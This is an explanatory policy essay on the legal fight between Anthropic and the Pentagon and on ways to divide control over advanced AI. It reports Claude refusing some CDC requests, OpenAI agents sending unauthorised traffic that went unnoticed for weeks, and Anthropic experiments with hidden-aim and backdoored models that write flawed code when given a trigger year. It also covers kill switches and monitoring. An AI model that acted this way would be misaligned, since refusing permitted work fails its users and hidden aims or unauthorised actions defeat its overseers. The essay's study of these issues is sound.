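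The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during a military conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic couldn't touch the model afterwards. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

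The majority had some evidence that Claude might refuse orders. In 2025, Claude had declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival models are also black boxes, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

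On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

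No decision on the rehearing was public by early December. The second designation remains in force until one is, while Lin's injunction blocks the first. Michael said in November that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

### The government's tools

The government has several ways to put pressure on a supplier, and the law limits each differently.

| Tool | What the law allows | Who can review it |
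|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | An agency can choose its suppliers, set its terms and stop buying | Courts can hear claims for breach of contract or retaliation, and losing bidders can protest |
| Section 3252 of the defence code | The secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them | Federal district courts, with some restrictions |
| Section 4713 of the procurement code | An agency can exclude a supplier if "any person" might sabotage or manipulate certain technology | The D.C. Circuit, if the supplier files within 60 days |
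| Defense Production Act | The president can make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | Federal courts, if the company sues or the government prosecutes it for refusing |

A government can ordinarily choose what it buys, and Lin left the Pentagon free not to buy Claude. She only required it to stop punishing Anthropic. But a decision to stop buying can be unlawful if its purpose is to silence a critic. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer wouldn't give a yes or no answer.

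Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010, mainly to stop hostile suppliers from hiding malicious code in military systems. Before using it, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and explain this to Congress. Lin found that Hegseth had only asserted that milder measures wouldn't work and hadn't told Congress which ones he had considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

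Section 3252 also restricts court review when the government limits what it discloses about a designation. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, and the government later filed its whole record in public.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, gives officials more discretion. The D.C. Circuit read "any person" to include a supplier with no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed and would have required malice under this law too. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the required notice but called the error harmless. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, agencies might now use the law against American companies whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

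The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to make a company drop its restrictions. Under federal rules, a supplier can normally reject a compulsory order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or orders something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have made both arguments. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, which seems fair, since the two restrictions were only contractual. But an order to retrain Claude to do things it now refuses would have been an order for a new product.

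### Who decides how an army uses AI?

Voters and legislators can hold a president and a secretary of war to account, but nobody elected Amodei. If he could forbid a lawful military use of AI, he would be making a small part of American defence policy. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people approved of his decision and others were furious, but voters had given him no authority to make it.

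Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower argument for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backs the Pentagon here. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. He is right that it would be dangerous for a contract to leave officers waiting for a company's permission during a battle. But Anthropic had much less control than that. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company might never have found out, and even if it had found out, it could only have sued or stopped supplying new models.

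A refusal also gives a company less power when it has more rivals. Suppose four developers could each do a job, and each has a 70% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 24%, so the government has a 76% chance of finding a willing supplier. With only one developer, that chance would be 30%.

When the government has several suppliers, a company that refuses has little veto power and does little to prevent abuse. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which undercuts his claim that it was trying to seize a veto over the military. But Anthropic's supporters can't argue both that its refusal didn't harm the Pentagon, which could buy elsewhere, and that the refusal was an important protection against abuse. A lone refusal can still force officials to defend their plans in public, and it may encourage other companies to refuse.

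A severe punishment has the opposite effect. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic, while the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A company willing to give up $500 million on principle would refuse if it stood to lose only the contract, but would give in if refusing cost $2 billion. Anthropic's rivals can make the same calculation, so by publicly announcing such a large penalty, the government made it less likely that any supplier would refuse next time.

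### Why a company might say no

Sellers often set terms, and the Pentagon had accepted these two restrictions for about two years. That supports Anthropic's right to refuse the new clause, but it doesn't entitle the company to keep the contract, because a buyer can also end the deal. Anthropic seems to have accepted this when it offered to help the Pentagon find a replacement.

Amodei's point about surveillance is more important. If an analyst can study the records of 50 people a day, studying 10 million people would take about 870 analysts a year, so no agency would do it without a very good reason. An AI system might do it in a day. If the agency had obtained the records legally, the search might be legal too, even though Congress had never voted on surveillance at that scale. A promise to follow the law protects the public less if expense, rather than the law, had been preventing such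 searches.

The usual reply, that Congress should change the law, is right, but that may take years, and a company that helps with surveillance in the meantime can't undo it afterwards. If Congress debated and approved such a programme, though, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law hadn't caught up. It would have to justify refusing on grounds of conscience or Claude's unreliability.

A company's refusal would also matter more if AI replaced the officials and soldiers who can now refuse an order themselves.

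### A reckless company and a careful government

Most of these arguments look different if the government is more careful than the company. Suppose a company called Bolt sells a powerful model with weak safeguards. The defence department wants to test the model for dangerous behaviour and publish the results, but Bolt's terms forbid testing without its permission, and Bolt refuses to change them.

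If sellers may set terms, Bolt still has the right to turn down the department's money. But if Bolt also sells its model to the public, its refusal leaves everyone exposed to a danger that nobody has measured. By contrast, Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance left the Americans who might have been watched no worse off. A company's right to withhold its help therefore doesn't include a right to escape safety rules that protect other people. This distinction is imperfect, because soldiers could die for lack of a better tool, but it holds both companies to the same standard.

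Bolt could also misuse the argument about outdated laws by ignoring an old safety rule and claiming that it doesn't suit modern AI. A careful secretary might be tempted to stretch an old law against Bolt. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the secretary could probably exclude Bolt's model as unreliable without proving that the company meant any harm. Many people who dislike the ruling against Anthropic would welcome that power. But anyone who wants courts to read the law narrowly for Anthropic has to accept the same reading for Bolt, which would leave the secretary to rely on ordinary procurement or ask Congress for a better law.

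In both cases, the government's argument about elections also justifies letting elected officials decide what the military buys and which safety rules companies must follow, but not letting them ruin a company for arguing with them, however reckless the company is. If the careful secretary could ruin Bolt for arguing, a less careful successor could do the same to Anthropic.

Refusal is weakest as a check on abuse, because it depends on the motives and judgment of the people refusing. Bolt's managers might refuse a useful test to hide a defect, or cut off a hospital during a cyberattack because they dislike the president. This is a reason to treat declining a new contract differently from withdrawing a service that people already depend on. If a company declines a contract for bad reasons, the government can usually buy from someone else, but if it cuts off a service without warning, people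 may be hurt before anyone can replace it. A contract can prevent this by requiring months of notice, and Anthropic had offered an orderly handover.

The argument for notice and a hearing holds up best under the reversal. If the Pentagon had shown Anthropic its memo before acting, the company could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude. A careful government would lose little by giving Bolt the same chance, since Lin accepted that officials can act first in a real emergency.

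Compulsion is harder to judge by this test. A careful president might use the Defense Production Act to make Bolt help defend hospitals against hackers, and few people would object. A president could also use it to demand a model for mass surveillance. A judge would probably ask whether each order served national defence, not whether it was wise, and both orders might pass. Congress could distinguish between them by letting the president compel a company to supply its model but not to drop a safety restriction, unless Congress had approved the use.

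## How could authority be divided so that no single holder has to be trusted?

A company that can refuse its government is a useful check only while the people who run it have good judgement. A better arrangement would survive a bad president, a bad chief executive or a bad safety agency. Several proposals aim for this, mostly for AGI. They are easiest to compare by asking who owns the project, who commands it, who can stop it and who can leave. The ability to leave matters because investors, engineers or countries that can take their money, skills or chips elsewhere have influence without having to win a vote.

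| Design | Who owns it | Who commands it | Who can stop it | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The state | The president | Congress and the courts, if they know enough | Staff, though they would have no rival to join |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Managers, and whoever holds most votes | The host government or the company | Investors, by selling; staff and customers, if there are rivals |
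| Intelsat-type project | Member countries and some companies, with 52% for the United States | A contractor, under a board that America can outvote | Founding countries, through kill switches | Members, if they can do without the best chips |
| Allied partnership | The companies' shareholders | Managers, under government contracts | The host government, and allies if the agreement is binding | Companies when contracts end; allies, with whatever they supply |
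| Small government stake | Private owners, with perhaps 5% for the state | Managers | Regulators and courts, as now | Any shareholder, by selling |

### Shares for anyone who can afford them

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped develop the racing model, wants private companies to build AGI and people all over the world to own shares in them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would let foreigners and their governments, including governments that compete with the United States, buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would set the safety rules. It could block a product, halt development until the company met certain standards, and vet staff to keep out spies. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

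There could be several such companies, which would be close to the present situation, or only one. A government that wanted only one could subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. Bostrom doesn't choose between these versions.

He expects the model to last because property law is old and well tested, while a new treaty organisation might take years to set up. Rich and powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure, and a rival country could profit from an American success instead of racing to prevent it.

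Promises alone might not reassure investors, so Bostrom suggests making the company less rewarding to seize. It could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the American government couldn't easily take them. It could also install remote kill switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while at least four valid messages arrived. It would then take at least six countries withholding their messages to shut down the data centres until the government respected their rights.

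Bostrom says open global investment would create a kind of "dual veto". A dangerous use of AI would need approval from both the government and the company, whereas in a national project it would need only the government's.

The company's veto is weak if there are many companies because, as Bostrom accepts, another can supply what the first refuses. A single company would have a stronger veto, but no competitor would be watching it. Bostrom also thinks AI might advance too quickly for ordinary regulation, in which case officials might have to meet the company regularly or work inside it. Working more closely together would make their two vetoes less independent.

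Protection against seizure doesn't stop a government from hurting a company in other ways. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, for example, didn't involve taking any shares. The protection could also stop a careful government from taking over a reckless company. Bostrom would still let the government shut down dangerous work, which is probably enough if the company obeys.

The US government could also restrict exports, so foreign shareholders might not be allowed to buy the best products of a company they partly owned. Bostrom expects countries such as China to continue their own projects for this reason, though perhaps with less urgency.

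### Does equal ownership mean equal representation?

Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a project owned by one country. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

Suppose everyone in the world is lined up from the smallest stake to the largest, and a plot shows the share of the total owned by people up to each point in the line. If only Americans own the project, and their stakes are equal, the plot stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The region under the plot is a triangle with a width of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area, *B*, is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is *1 − 2B*, or about 0.96.

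Bostrom bases his estimate of the Gini coefficient for share ownership on a 2022 estimate of 0.889 for the world's wealth. Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of wealth. He therefore puts the coefficient for shares at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, slightly more equal than the American project.

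The comparison assumes that Americans would share control of a national project equally, which favors the project, and that foreigners would get no share, which counts against it. It also assumes that ownership of an AGI company would be distributed as share ownership is today, although founders and early investors usually own far more of a new company. Bostrom points out that taxes on the company's profits would pay for public services and reduce inequality further.

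Small changes can reverse the result. If a project belonged equally to the citizens of the United States and eight allies, about 9% of the world's population, it would score about 0.91, which is no worse than share ownership.

Influence may also be much less equal than ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's public shareholders can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A single special share gives the seven founders the other 50.1% on nearly every question. The company warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If people around the world owned Anthropic's public shares in the pattern Bostrom assumes, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.95 to 0.96, much the same as for the American project.

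Anthropic does divide authority in another way, by having an independent trust with no financial stake elect most of its directors. But the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to work through the directors it chose.

Even a Gini coefficient for voting power doesn't measure who can win a vote. Suppose Americans had 52% of the votes and everyone else shared the remaining 48% equally. The coefficient would be only about 0.48, yet Americans could win every majority vote if they voted together. The measure also gives no weight to people who own nothing but could be harmed. Bostrom replies that poor people would have even less influence over a purely American project, and that governments or charities could buy shares for them. That is a reasonable defence of his model against an American project, but shareholders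 still wouldn't represent everyone else. His figures are better evidence about who would receive the profits than about who would have control.

### An Intelsat for AI

From the 1960s Intelsat, an organisation of governments, built a global satellite network. Members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and how much they used it. The United States dominated it at first, but other countries gradually gained power.

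Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* borrows heavily from this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would invite other countries, including China, to join. Members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

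The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Later members could buy 23%, and the last 10% would be for countries that followed the project's rules. Since votes would depend on ownership, the United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

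The founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a decision. If every share carried a vote, all the other countries would have 33%, just too little to block it. The design therefore restrains the United States through its allies, but gives countries such as China and India little protection against those allies.

The founding countries would each keep part of the encrypted model weights, so no country could run a stolen part by itself. Their leaders would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, and half of those data centres would be in the United States. But a data centre has to put the weights together to run a model, so splitting them protects a stored copy better than one already running in the United States.

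Forethought gives several reasons why America might join an international project. America would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, which depends on Dutch machines and Asian factories. If it refused, the supplying countries could threaten to withhold their products. But Forethought admits that America might reject foreign kill switches, and suggests a weaker version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The note is unfinished, and its author has become less sure that such a project is desirable.

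### Allies without a new organisation

An allied public-private partnership would be less ambitious. Companies would keep their shareholders and build the models, while a few friendly governments provided secure sites, chips and intelligence about spies. Contracts would give the governments the right to approve the most dangerous uses. Much of this arrangement already exists in the defence industry. Bostrom describes how the American government vets contractors' staff, places its own employees in their plants and limits foreign control. A partnership could therefore start sooner than an organisation modelled on Intelsat.

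An ally's veto is hard to preserve. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. But most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 law that largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. An allied veto over AI would be more likely to last if it were in a public treaty that legislators had approved, and even more likely if the ally controlled something the project needed.

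Allies could also leave and build their own systems. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created Airbus partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners, and Forethought notes that Airbus now has most of the market. But Airbus needed decades to catch up, and an ally that lost its say over AGI might not have that long.

### When the state owns shares

Small government shareholdings would change the present arrangement least. The 5% stake in OpenAI reported in July would belong to a government-backed fund that would also hold 5% of other leading AI companies, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which invests public wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. It isn't clear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would take part, and Congress would probably have to approve the plan.

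A 5% shareholder can't control a company, but the government would also be OpenAI's customer and regulator. Suppose a safety agency wants to delay a model for three months, and the delay would reduce OpenAI's value by a tenth. The fund would lose about $4.3 billion of its $42.6 billion, and the Pentagon would have to wait for a tool it wanted. If the agency, the fund and the Pentagon all answered to the same president, the agency might find it hard to insist on the delay.

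Companies may see this as an advantage. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) warns that a small stake could cost a company less than strict rules or an antitrust case.

The government already has this problem in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump was considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, in which he personally holds shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* adds that nobody manages the government's holdings as a whole. Its Intel stake reached $61 billion, then fell to about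 $41 billion in a few weeks. Officials may hesitate to announce a rule that could cause a similar fall.

Kalash would put any stake in a separate public fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none. It would either stay off company boards or appoint independent directors with a narrow financial task. The companies would get no exemption from safety, liability or competition law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue.

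This would stop officials from using the shares to control a model's output, but the fund would still lose money when a regulator acted. Holding equal stakes in all the large companies would reduce the temptation to favour one, but it would give the government a reason to regulate the whole industry lightly and protect it from start-ups. The added conflict of interest may be modest in the long run, because the government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits. But a share price responds to a new rule the same day, and a president can boast about the price.

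For safety, the power to stop an AI company would be more useful than a share of its profits. The U.S. government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let an independent agency block a dangerous release without giving the agency a financial interest in the company. If the president held the veto personally, it would add to the concentration of power these designs are meant to prevent.

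Anthropic has tried to share its wealth without involving the state by putting about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. This avoids the regulatory conflict, but when the company announced the plan, it hadn't settled who would decide how to spend the money, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

### Safeguards for any design

Whoever owns the project, some safeguards could make it harder for one person to misuse it.

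| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve a dangerous use | Anyone who could otherwise order it alone | Whoever can replace the approvers or rewrite the software that checks for their approval |
| Experts inspect models for hidden loyalties | The people who train the models | Whoever controls the inspectors' access, or can change a model afterwards |
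| The law protects whistleblowers | Managers and officials who hide abuse | An employer that replaces its staff with AI, or a leader who dismisses the officials who receive reports |
| Legislators can see secret programmes | The president and the agencies | Officials who withhold information, or a majority that doesn't ask for it |
| Powers expire | Whoever holds them | Legislators who renew them out of habit, or a leader who can ignore the deadline |

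Requiring several approvals works well for some routine tasks. Since 2010, the organisation that manages the internet's address system has needed several key-holders from different countries to use its master key. American nuclear missile crews also need at least two officers to launch, but that rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A similar rule for AI would have to cover the person at the top. It could, for example, require approval from the president, a judge and a legislator before the government used a model for mass surveillance.

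Inspection for hidden loyalties is much less proven. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Inspectors therefore need much more than ordinary customer access. The teams also knew the model had a hidden aim, and a plotter would try harder to hide it. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

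Inspectors can at least check that nobody swaps the model after the inspection. They can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of the copy in use. This won't reveal a loyalty they missed, or harmful instructions that someone gives the model later.

Most of the evidence for whistleblowers comes from corporate fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the main financial regulator (7%). But most of the employees whose names became public said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different work. Employees came forward more often in health care, where the law can give them a share of the money the government recovers, so rewards, as well as protection, may encourage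 people to report.

California's AI law bars large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. Someone in a secret federal project would probably have to report to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Reports should therefore also go to people the president can't dismiss, such as members of Congress. To protect staff who object before a decision is made, *Who Can Say No?* proposes that only an outside supervisor see their names.

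Congress can be an effective check when it has documents and experts. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed illegal spying on Americans, and Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and a court to approve national security wiretaps. Briefing only a few leaders works less well. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance programme but couldn't discuss it with his staff. He wrote to the vice president that he couldn't fully evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Legislators who oversee an AI project would need their own cleared experts, with access to test results and records of how officials used the models. Democrats won control of Congress in November and are expected to investigate the government's shareholdings, so they may soon find out how much an unwilling administration will show them.

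Expiry dates have worked best when the power ended unless legislators voted to keep it. The government used one section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That section was due to expire in 2015, which gave Congress an occasion to end the collection, and it lapsed in 2020 when Congress didn't renew it. National emergencies expire after a year, but the president can renew them without a vote in Congress, and presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran going for more than four decades. An emergency power over AI should therefore expire unless people who don't hold it vote to renew it.

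Forethought's treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States would have 52% of the votes and could block any replacement it disliked, so the treaty should say what happens if the members can't agree in time. Bostrom's scheme would enforce expiry technically, because the data centres would stop if too few countries renewed their consent through signed messages.

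### Acting in an emergency

The obvious objection is that a project with many vetoes can't act quickly. In Poland's old parliament, any single member could end a session and cancel the laws it had passed. By the eighteenth century this had crippled the government, and foreign powers could block reform by bribing one member. A country under attack from AI-assisted hackers can't wait for every official to approve a response.

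Requiring a majority instead of unanimity solves much of this problem. Suppose five people from different institutions each have a 90% chance of approving a necessary response in time, and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one. If all five must agree, the necessary response has only a 59% chance of going ahead. If any three are enough, the necessary response has a 99% chance and the abusive one has a 6% chance. These figures assume that the five decide independently. If they all belonged to the president's party, the abusive response would be much more likely to pass.

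Stopping a dangerous system should also need fewer people than starting one. One duty officer could halt a training run, while restarting it would need three approvals. *Who Can Say No?* recommends following the example of Toyota, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to stop the line without fear of punishment. The paper also points to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move beyond a preset limit. An AI project could likewise stop a training run automatically if an agent got out of its test environment. A sudden stop could hurt people if hospitals were using the model, so a service that people depend on needs a backup before anyone gets the power to turn it off.

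Some emergencies require a government to use a dangerous ability immediately. It could get approval beforehand for specific defensive actions, such as finding and repairing weaknesses in hospital networks. For other actions, one official could act alone for up to 48 hours, unless three of the five approvers extended the permission. An official could still do great damage in that time, so the exception shouldn't cover irreversible actions, such as releasing a model's weights.

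Backup procedures can weaken a safeguard too. When the pandemic prevented travel in April 2020, some of the internet's key-holders sent their keys to the organisation's staff and watched the ceremony remotely. The system kept working, but the staff temporarily held keys that were meant to limit their power. The rules for an AI project should specify who can use a backup procedure and who checks its use afterwards.

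A single decision-maker can also be slow. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The company could have stopped the agents during those weeks without anyone's permission. An automatic limit on unauthorised traffic might have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face.
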